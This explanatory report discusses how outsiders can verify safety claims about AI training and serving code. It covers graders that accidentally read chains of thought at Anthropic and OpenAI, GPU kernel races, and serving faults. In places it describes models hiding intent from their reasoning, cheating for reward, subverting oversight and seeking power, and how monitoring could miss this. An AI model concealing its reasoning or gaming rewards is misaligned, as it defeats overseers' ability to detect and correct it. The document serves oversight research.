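# Independent Verification of Safety-Critical AI Software When Specialist Reviewers Are Scarce

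## The code that trains and runs AI models, and what verifying it means

Independent verification of AI software means that someone outside a company, with no stake in it, confirms that a specific claim about the company's AI models holds for the code that trains and runs them. Code is safety-critical if its failure would make a stated safety claim false. AI companies now make many safety claims, but only a few specialists can read some of the underlying code, and many of those specialists work for the same companies.

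One such claim is that no grader read the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A grader produces the score and can be an ordinary program or another language model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes language-model graders as models that read transcripts and produce scores, which then inform the reward.

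The claim matters because developers monitor their models partly by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that intends to cheat, which is easier to catch if it writes that intention down. If a grader scores the reasoning as well as the answer, training can push the model towards reasoning that reads well regardless of what the model then does. OpenAI has already accidentally let graders read the chain of thought in some training runs. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with it.

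Outside groups have started to examine claims of this kind from inside OpenAI. In November 2026, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the four claims that Apollo is to assess: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Anyone assessing the last claim would want to know what the graders read.

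### From the training loop down to the chip

The training loop is the top-level program. It picks tasks, has the model attempt them, builds a transcript of each attempt, sends the transcript to the grader, turns the score into a reward and updates the model. Whether the grader receives the model's reasoning depends mostly on the lines of code that assemble the grader's input.

Those lines call a framework, usually PyTorch. This library supplies matrix multiplication and similar operations as ready-made functions and works out how each of the model's numbers should change. On a graphics processor (GPU), each of these operations launches one or more GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of GPU threads run at once. GPU kernels are unrelated to the Linux kernel.

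Engineers write GPU kernels in languages such as CUDA C++ or Triton. A compiler translates the kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's virtual instruction set, and a further step turns PTX into SASS, the machine code that runs on a particular chip. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026), a paper on checking kernels automatically, notes that PTX is the lowest-level instruction set NVIDIA publicly documents.

The serving engine runs a trained model. It collects requests, groups them into batches and returns the answers. During training, it also generates the model's attempts and runs the grader if the grader is a language model.

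| Layer | Who can usually read it | Is the source open? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop and grader | Software engineers who know machine learning | Rarely, at the leading closed laboratories |
| Framework | The same engineers, apart from its GPU code | Yes, for PyTorch |
| GPU kernels | Specialists in GPU code | Partly: public repositories hold thousands, while NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and many in-house kernels are closed |
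| Compiler | Compiler engineers | Yes for Triton; no for NVIDIA's step from PTX to machine code |
| Machine code | Very few people | No, and NVIDIA does not publicly document the instruction set |
| Serving engine | Software engineers, apart from its kernels | Yes for vLLM and SGLang; rarely for laboratories' own engines |

The code that bears most directly on the claim about graders is fairly easy to read but hard to get access to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. But the access lists for Apollo, METR and Transluce that thezvi quotes cover items such as checkpoints (saved copies of a model), evaluation results and monitoring records, and none mentions source code. The lists may be incomplete. METR had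 asked for more access, writing in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same codebase access as an employee studying similar questions, including training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Kernels are often easy to obtain, but few people have the expertise to judge them. Vu and Tan collected 2,408 production kernels from 41 public GitHub repositories and found 82 bugs in them. Reviewing a laboratory's private kernels requires both that expertise and the laboratory's permission.

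### How a GPU runs a kernel

A programmer writes a kernel as instructions for a single thread. The GPU runs the same instructions in thousands of threads, and each thread uses its own index number to find its share of the data. The GPU groups threads into warps of 32, and several warps make up a thread block. The threads in a block share a small, fast scratchpad called shared memory.

When threads share memory, a thread that needs a value from another has to wait until that value has been written. Programmers usually ensure this with a barrier, a point in the code that no thread in the block may pass until all of them have reached it. In the older style of kernel, the threads of a block load a tile of data into shared memory, wait at a barrier, and then compute on the tile. Threads in different blocks can't synchronize this way during an ordinary launch, so programmers split a computation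 that needs results from all the blocks into several launches.

The older style wastes time because the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. Recent NVIDIA chips therefore offer asynchronous copies, in which a thread starts a copy and moves on to its next instruction before the copy has finished. The tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication, can also work asynchronously. Some warps then move data while others compute.

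Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026), in *SentryWard*, walk through a small matrix multiplication of this type, with one block of 128 threads in four warps. One warp orders copies of the next two input tiles into shared memory. Another orders the tensor cores to multiply the tiles that are already there. At the end all four warps copy the result out to the GPU's main memory. The kernel needs three signals to keep this straight:

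- both tiles have arrived, so the multiplication may start;
- the multiplication has finished reading the tiles, so new data may overwrite them;
- the final result is complete, so the warps may copy it out.

If the programmer forgets to wait for the last signal, the kernel still compiles and runs. The answer is right if the tensor cores finish before the copying starts, but it can be wrong otherwise. This is a data race, in which two accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write, happen in no guaranteed order, so the result can depend on timing. Wu and colleagues report a closely related missing wait in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of building blocks for fast kernels.

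A good general programmer could read the faulty version from top to bottom and miss the mistake, because it is a missing line and the lines that are present are all correct. To notice it, a reader has to know which instructions finish before the next one begins and which are still running. That knowledge is a large part of what separates a specialist reviewer, someone who can judge optimised GPU code, from a competent software engineer.

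### Why two correct programs can give different answers

Even a kernel with every wait in place may not reproduce the output of another correct kernel. The reason is the way computers add. A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay on why language models give varying answers, has a three-number example:

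(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In ordinary arithmetic both lines equal 0.1. But 10²⁰ has 21 digits, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps only about 16, so adding 0.1 to it changes nothing. The first line does that addition before the subtraction, so it gives 0. The second cancels the large numbers first and gives 0.1.

Less extreme numbers can show the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Added in that order, the first two cancel and leave 0.2. Adding 0.2 before −0.1 gives an intermediate sum of 0.3, which needs rounding, and the error stays in the total. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the two orders give roughly 0.2002 and 0.2012, half a percent apart. With more terms, more totals are possible. Thinking Machines added four numbers and their negatives, whose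 true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums. A fast kernel splits each sum into pieces to keep the hardware busy, and the split determines the order of addition. Thinking Machines multiplied a single row by a matrix, then did so again with the row in a batch of 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect that row's result, but on the GPU the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The individual terms in these sums reach a million in size and largely cancel.

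Thinking Machines argues that when a language model in normal use gives different answers to the same request, the main cause is variation in how many other requests reach the server at that moment. This load sets the batch size, which can change the order of addition. The program would give the same output every time if it received exactly the same batch, but users can't see the batch, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. Some GPU kernels do give varying results because their threads finish in no fixed order, but Thinking Machines found that this mostly doesn't explain the variation in normal use. The same multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times, gave identical bits every time.

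Changing the chip adds another source of difference. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that high-performance libraries such as cuBLAS choose among many kernels according to the chip and the shape of the matrices, so two chips may use different ones. Tensor cores also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that are not officially documented.

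This rules out the simplest test, which is to check that two programs meant to do the same thing give identical outputs. Correct kernels can differ in the last digits, so reviewers have to allow a margin of error. A close match is then weaker evidence that a kernel is correct, because a margin wide enough for correct kernels can also admit a slightly wrong one.

### Why engineers keep rewriting the same operators

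Vu and Tan point out that a few dozen operators, such as matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, account for nearly all the computation in a large language model. A small team could plausibly read one carefully written version of each. If that were all the code to verify, the work would not strain the supply of specialists much.

The trouble is that each operator exists in many versions. The framework already has a correct but slow version, so engineers write another only if it's faster or cheaper to run. Which version is fastest depends on the chip. Engineers rewrote attention, the operation that relates each word in a text to the others, when NVIDIA's Ampere generation introduced asynchronous copies, and again when the Hopper generation added new matrix instructions and a dedicated unit for moving tiles of data.

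How a kernel adds numbers also depends on the number format and the workload. A kernel that accumulates in low precision needs different handling from one that accumulates in higher precision. A model can process many words of a prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one piece at a time. When there are many rows to process, a kernel can give each processor core its own rows. With only a few, most cores would sit idle, so the engineer splits each row's sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition again.

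Different software projects add more versions. Vu and Tan observe that the serving engines vLLM and SGLang each ship their own kernel for the same normalisation step. One kernel accepts inputs of any size, while the other is tuned for the sizes its developers expect.

Tuning is also difficult. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* describes experiments with low-precision matrix multiplication on eight GPU models from three vendors. On all the high-performing GPUs, some matrix sizes ran near the chip's peak speed while adjacent sizes ran at about half that speed or less. Developers therefore have to retune their code for each new GPU family, and library developers with limited time focus on the operations that customers use most. Some teams write in lower-level languages than usual to gain speed, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did when it wrote kernel code directly in PTX.

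A review of a kernel soon goes out of date. When a specialist approves an attention kernel for one chip, format and workload, that approval is very little evidence that its replacement is correct, and the replacement may arrive within months. Kernels are also being written faster. Wu and colleagues note that they now come from compilers and, increasingly, AI agents as well as human experts. The number of people who can read them has not grown comparably. However, the mathematical function hardly changes from one rewrite to the next, so a reviewer nearly always has a slow, trusted version to compare against, which most software lacks.

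### Verification, evaluation, audit and assurance

People use "verification", "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, and a company can benefit if readers mistake a limited exercise for a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, gives definitions worth keeping to. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

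Assurance is a reader's justified confidence, based on the result, that the claim is true. It comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels.

The OpenAI assessments involve different kinds of work, only some of which is verification. Apollo's job is largely verification, because it has four statements to check that are either true or false. METR is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This is evaluation, and it could find something important without confirming any claim. Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and ITPro reports that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders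 little reason to believe a particular claim.

It also matters that verification is independent. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. A careful internal review can catch real faults, but people outside the company still have to trust what the company tells them.

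Publishing more wouldn't be enough either. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. A contract can give a reviewer access to confidential code, but the reviewer still needs the expertise to spot errors such as a missing wait in a matrix multiplication.

Most of the code relevant to the claim about graders is ordinary, and a competent engineer with permission to read the training loop could do much of the checking. It is harder to verify that the model on sale computes the same thing as the model that passed the safety tests, because that depends on the serving engine, the kernels and the compiler. Which steps in checking such claims need a specialist reviewer, and which are held up only by a lack of access, money or a better method?

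## Working out which code a safety claim depends on

Whether a review needs a specialist depends on which code could make a safety claim false, so the reviewer has to identify that code before reading anything closely. The reviewer writes the claim precisely, lists the code that could make it false, notes the expertise and access needed to review each part, and ranks the parts by how much damage a fault would do.

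### Writing the claim

Most published safety claims are too broad to trace to code. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company argues that its model Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it helpfully breaks the argument into four claims:

- current training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistently held goals;
- testing found no evidence of such goals in this model;
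- the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that testing;
- the model is too limited in opaque reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

Opaque reasoning is reasoning that doesn't show up in the chain of thought. The claim about its limits is weaker if training has taught the model to keep things out of its chain of thought, and whether it has depends on identifiable code.

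In the changelog of an earlier system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. "Training on" could mean several things. The reward code might read the reasoning. A filter might read the reasoning in old transcripts and choose which of them a new model learns to imitate. Or the model might sometimes write reasoning-like text in its visible answers, so that pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists such a filter as an exception to the company's practice and acknowledges that this spillover is possible. A reviewer who checked only the reward code could truthfully confirm the claim and still mislead a reader who took it to cover the filter too.

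Sometimes the developer hasn't decided what it is claiming. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an earlier model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid showing reasoning to graders. A reviewer can't determine from the code whether the company broke a rule it hadn't clearly adopted.

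A checkable version of the claim is "During the reinforcement learning of model M, no program or model that computed the reward received text from M's chain of thought." This specifies the model, the stage of training, the text, and which programs and models must not receive it. The filter and the spillover each need a separate claim.

### Listing, marking and ranking the parts

To list the code, the reviewer can trace the data from both ends. They follow every copy of the reasoning text forward to see which functions receive it, then trace the reward back through everything that contributed to it. Any function on both paths could make the claim false.

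The list should include settings as well as programs. Suppose a company claims that a filter screens every conversation for help with biological weapons. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with the filter's code and still miss that it was never turned on for one product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure of this general kind.

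The list may also include the code that trained older models. Early in training, Claude Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models wrote. Anthropic traces this chain back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The narrow claim about M's own reinforcement learning can be true even if M inherited the habit that the claim is meant to rule out. A broader claim, that nothing ever pushed M to hide its reasoning, would depend on the code that trained its predecessors, and some of the engineers who wrote that code and the logs from those training runs may be gone.

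Expertise and access need separate marks because a reviewer can have one without the other. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report from outside, it received non-public evidence, including a fuller version of the report. But even an unredacted report contains only what the developer already knows, so to find an error that the developer has missed, a reviewer needs the code or the records of what the code did.

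When reviewers are scarce, a ranking determines what they check. The share of training or traffic that a fault would affect is an obvious measure, but it also matters whether anyone would notice the fault and how much of the safety argument depends on the claim. Anthropic has ranked its own environments (training tasks together with the programs that score them) in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It then resumed most reinforcement learning with an automated classifier in place, but kept some high-risk environments paused until people could review them by hand.

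### The graders that saw the chain of thought

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected environments covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from preference models, which score answers, so the reasoning could directly influence the scores. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood Research applies it to all three models.

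Anthropic had already found a smaller error in Opus 4.6. The company's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in February, reported that the reward had taken reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse, and they occurred disproportionately late in training. The card's account of the problem still gave only this figure after a revision on 6 March. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the larger error in the same model, so finding one error evidently hadn't led to a complete public account of the others.

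It's unclear how long the larger error went unnoticed. Anthropic's description doesn't include when it began or how it was found, and a footnote at that point marks a redaction. The error began before Opus 4.6, an affected model, came out in early February. It became public on 7 April, at least two months after that release. The April figures may not be final. Anthropic published another risk report in August, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) has a heading about it that reads "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

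OpenAI's error was similar. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of single attempts) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood says it's unclear whether that is a percentage of all the model's reinforcement learning or only a portion. OpenAI found the problem when it ran a new system for automatically detecting training on the chain of thought over past training runs. Redwood gives no dates for the error.

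Outsiders had little chance of spotting this from the models' behaviour. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, and had noted how openly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave. Redwood's researchers know this subject well, but they were judging from what the models wrote, and the fault was in what the graders received.

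### What would have caught the grading errors

Redwood Research suggests that someone could probably have caught Anthropic's larger error by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. If a fraction *p* of episodes is faulty, the chance that *n* random samples include no faulty one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 100, that is about 0.0002, or one in 4,000. The same calculation is less encouraging for the other errors:

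| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, larger error | About 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | About 200 |
| Anthropic, smaller error | Under 0.01% | At least 99% | At least 30,000 |

These figures assume that the samples come from the whole run and that the reader recognises reasoning text on sight. The reader also has to be looking for it, and Redwood suspects miscommunication about the goal may have been part of the problem at Anthropic. Random reading is not a practical way to find the smaller error. Redwood suggests focusing some of the reading on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. It thinks even the smaller error could have affected behaviour because it came so late, which is a reason not to rank faults by share alone.

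Redwood also proposes an automated test that can run at scale. The reviewer takes a finished trajectory, changes only the chain of thought, scores it again and checks whether the reward changes. If it changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. The test can miss a grader that receives the reasoning but is barely affected by it, whereas a log of the grader's inputs would show whether it received the reasoning.

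Neither method requires knowledge of GPUs. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It labels this part of its article wild speculation. It guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

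Anthropic did examine its environments, but for other problems. Before training Mythos Preview, it checked them for ways to earn reward by cheating and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and it fixed many faults. For the earlier Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full training codebase and extensive information about each environment. Opus 4.5 scored each environment for whether it might encourage a model to seek power, and no score exceeded 18 out of 100. The 8% error affected Opus 4.6, among other models, so Opus 4.5 apparently had access to the relevant code but was asked about a different problem.

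### Three faults in serving Claude

The claim that the model on sale behaves like the model that passed the safety tests depends on different code. Anthropic's experience in August and September 2025 shows how such a claim can fail. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of the same quality from all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse.

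One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, made it much worse on 29 August, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while most had none. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September.

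Another fault corrupted the output. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers, and a performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that rarely belonged in the answer. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai script in the middle of the reply. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

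The remaining fault was in XLA, the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into TPU instructions. To generate text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could then run at different precisions and give different results, and the model sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

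In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The code used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly. This shortcut is supposed to risk only small errors, and only among unlikely tokens. The compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

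Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. It reported the share of requests affected only for the routing error, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three faults did the most harm.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups, didn't catch the problems. Anthropic says Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final result can miss a fault along the way. The evaluations were also noisy, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, making the bad answers harder to find and reproduce. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

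A reviewer who listed only the code for the model and its kernels would have left out the routing rules. A list made in July 2025 might have included the December workaround, but only as a patch for a token that sometimes went missing, because the engineers didn't yet know it was also hiding a compiler bug. A routine load-balancing change multiplied the routing error, so the list also has to record which later changes would reopen the review.

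### How much of this needed a specialist

The documents mostly support the view that the grading errors were a problem of access rather than expertise. OpenAI found its own errors with an automated scan, and the checks Redwood proposes consist of reading text and comparing scores. A competent engineer with the reward code and the logs could do this.

It is harder to work out how much harm the errors did. Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. OpenAI retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, to compare the results, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Redwood Research found that the evidence couldn't exclude some subtle but important effects. This work lacked money for computing and a good enough way to measure the damage, and a specialist in GPU code would not have helped much with either.

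Only one of the three serving faults was in a compiler, so the simple reading is mostly wrong for them. A reviewer checking the routing error would need the routing rules and records of where requests went, which an ordinary infrastructure engineer can understand. Anthropic doesn't explain the output corruption in enough detail to judge who could have found its cause. But one of the company's remedies was to test for unexpected characters before deployment, and running that test doesn't require understanding TPUs.

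Even the compiler bug needed specialists for only part of the work. Anthropic's engineers took a small program that reproduced the bug to the XLA engineers who had developed the top-k algorithm, and the two teams worked on a fix. Stopping the harm was simpler, and Anthropic did it by rolling back the change. It did so on Opus 3 because user reports were compatible with the bug, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had not reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4.

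However, an outside reviewer who has to confirm the claim in advance has a harder job, with no complaints to follow and no recent change to undo. Even a specialist couldn't confirm it just by reading Anthropic's source code, which could look correct while the compiler turned it into something else. Numerical tests against an ordinary processor would have had a better chance of finding the bug, as long as they included the batch sizes that triggered it. Choosing those sizes well takes some of the same scarce knowledge.

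### A worked example

The table applies the procedure to the claim about reward code and M's chain of thought. The ranks reflect how directly each part could expose the reasoning and how many episodes a single fault might affect.

| Part | How it could make the claim false | Who can check it | Access needed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code that assembles the grader's input | It passes on the whole transcript, reasoning included | General engineer | Source code and logged grader inputs | High |
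| Each environment's own reward code | It reads the transcript directly and bypasses the shared code | General engineer, though there may be many environments | Source code for every environment, with sample inputs from each | High |
| Code that separates reasoning from answer | It misses a marker and leaves reasoning in the answer | General engineer who knows the model's output format | Raw outputs beside the separated versions | High |
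| Run settings and code versions | The run used different code from the code under review | General engineer | Training records and version history | High |
| Logging code | It records something other than what the grader received | General engineer | Source code and a live test | Medium |
| Memory handling in the serving engine | It mixes one request's text or stored data with another's | Specialist in serving systems | Engine source code and stress tests | Low |
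| GPU kernels and compiler | A memory fault exposes data from another request | Specialist reviewer | Kernel source code, compiled code and the hardware | Low |

A general engineer can check every part that ranks high or medium. The parts that need a specialist, the kernels and compiler, rank low because an ordinary arithmetic mistake in a kernel might change a score but wouldn't expose any reasoning to the grader. They would rank near the top for the claim that the served model matches the tested one, because an arithmetic mistake is enough to make that claim false.

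## Reading low-level code by hand

The obvious way to judge a GPU kernel is to read it. Wu and colleagues give a small matrix multiplication in which one warp loads data while another computes. The pseudocode is about 45 lines long, short enough to follow in full.

### A matrix multiplication with one wait missing

The kernel multiplies a matrix with 128 rows by a matrix with 128 columns, one pair of tiles at a time. It keeps the running total in tensor memory, an on-chip memory that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs provide for the tensor cores' results. For each pair of tiles:

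1. A thread in the first warp waits until the tensor cores have finished reading the previous tiles.
2. It announces on a signal called "full" that 16,384 numbers are on their way, and starts two copies of 8,192 numbers each.
3. Each copy lowers the outstanding count when it finishes. When the count reaches zero, "full" releases a thread in the second warp.
4. That thread orders the tensor cores to multiply the tiles and add the product to the running total. It then carries on without waiting for them.

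When the tensor cores finish the last pair, they trigger a signal called "mma_done". All 128 threads wait for this signal, and each then copies one row of the result to main memory.

Without that final wait, which is a single line, two orders of events are possible:

| Step | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thread orders the last multiplication | A thread orders the last multiplication |
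| 2 | The tensor cores write the result | The threads read tensor memory |
| 3 | "mma_done" fires | The tensor cores write the result |
| 4 | The threads read tensor memory | "mma_done" fires |

A quick test would probably expose this fault, because two of the four warps have no other work and would reach the reading step almost at once. Someone who only reads the code has to know several things to notice it:

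- Even the thread that ordered the multiplication can read the result too early, whereas in ordinary code a line can rely on the lines above it.
- The tensor cores write to the same memory that the threads read at the end. The write is in a separate function, further up.
- "Full" and a second signal, "empty", protect only the input tiles. The code switches from "empty" to "mma_done" for the last pair of tiles, in a condition on one line.
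- The faulty version still has a wait just after the read. It makes each thread wait for its own copy out of tensor memory and does nothing about the multiplication, but it's easy to mistake for the missing one.

A kernel can also fail with every wait in place. In another variant from Wu and colleagues, the first warp announces its two copies separately. If the first copy finishes before the warp announces the second, the outstanding count reaches zero early and the multiplication starts with one tile missing. To find this bug, the reader has to work out what the count could be at each moment under every possible timing.

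Other faults depend on a detail of the PTX manual. The threads of a warp can swap values directly with an instruction called a shuffle. PTX doesn't guarantee that a memory access before the shuffle has finished by the time another thread acts after it, though a programmer might assume it does. Wu and colleagues found a kernel in FlashInfer, a library for serving language models, in which one thread reads a slot just before the shuffles and all 32 threads write to it afterwards. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

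Engineers also have a reason to remove synchronisation, which can slow a kernel. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), Hazy Research's article on a library of fast kernels, describes two fences in a matrix multiplication, which are instructions that make sure earlier loads and copies have finished and their results are visible to the tensor cores. The fences slowed the kernel by roughly 20 to 30 trillion operations a second. To find out whether the kernel needed them, the engineers had to work through PTX's memory consistency model, the rules on when a write by one thread becomes visible to others. A reviewer who finds a kernel without the fences has to repeat this reasoning, and Wu and colleagues' tool, SentryWard, doesn't check fences.

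### Where reading the source stops

The GPU runs compiled code, not the source code. *Warpline* (2026), a paper on tracing kernels in their compiled form, points out that compilation can interleave operations from different parts of the source and add synchronisation that isn't written there.

A reviewer can reach different conclusions from a program's source and its machine code, as an example kernel in CUTLASS shows. Each thread starts to read its result from tensor memory and then signals that the kernel may free that memory, without waiting for the read to finish. Wu and colleagues wrote a fix that adds the wait, but version 13.2 of NVIDIA's CUDA tools already added it during compilation, so the fix didn't change the machine code. A reviewer reading the source would therefore report a fault that this build doesn't have, while one reading the machine code would pass the kernel even though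 the next compiler version might not add the wait.

Compilers can introduce errors too, as XLA did for Anthropic. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) is a retrospective by a researcher who worked for years on GPUVerify, a tool that proves kernels free of data races. Audiences often asked him whether they could trust the GPU compiler. Christopher Lidbury, an undergraduate he recruited, built a program that generates random kernels and compares how different compilers handle them. The program found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a GPU programming language, mostly in commercial products.

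Sometimes the machine code doesn't exist until the kernel runs. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that if a program doesn't include machine code for the chip it runs on, the GPU driver compiles the PTX at run time. A driver update could therefore change the machine code even if the program stays the same. To know what ran, a reviewer needs the driver version or, better, a copy of the machine code from the server.

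Reviewers can read a kernel's compiled machine code, even in closed libraries such as cuBLAS. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* documents two tools, cuobjdump and nvdisasm, that print the instructions. In *PTX miscompiled to SASS in a specific case (shared memory buffer index)?*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum dumped the machine code this way and came to suspect that the compiler was miscalculating a memory position at higher optimisation levels. One user's suspicion doesn't establish a compiler bug, but the post shows that a reader can trace a problem below the source code.

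No compiler can change a fixed binary any further, so *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) suggests analysing one. It adds that the chip issues the binary's instructions in order, although memory accesses can still finish out of order. However, NVIDIA has not fully documented these instructions, so outsiders work out their behaviour by experiment. *SFU-Sim* (2026) did this for the unit that computes special functions, by building a software model and comparing its output with the GPU's bit by bit. Knowledge of one chip may not carry over to the next. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) found that a 4-bit multiplication in PTX runs on the tensor cores of two other GPU generations, but on Hopper it becomes a series of ordinary integer instructions on the general-purpose cores.

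DeepSeek has published two examples of engineers relying on behavior that the documentation doesn't cover. One is in *DeepEP*, its library for moving data between GPUs when a model sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks. In their notes on the library, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe using a load instruction meant for read-only data to read data that other processors are changing. PTX leaves the result undefined. Their first version was much faster than the proper method but could return wrong data. They then added a modifier that tells the chip not to keep the data in its nearest cache. The kernels passed their tests on Hopper GPUs, although the explanation they give for why this works begins with "we guess".

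A reviewer relying on the PTX manual would reject this code, while one relying on the tests would accept it for Hopper. Being better at reading code wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the answer depends on how NVIDIA built the cache. The notes include a switch for turning the trick off on other chips. According to the notes on the second version of *DeepEP*, that switch applies only to older methods.

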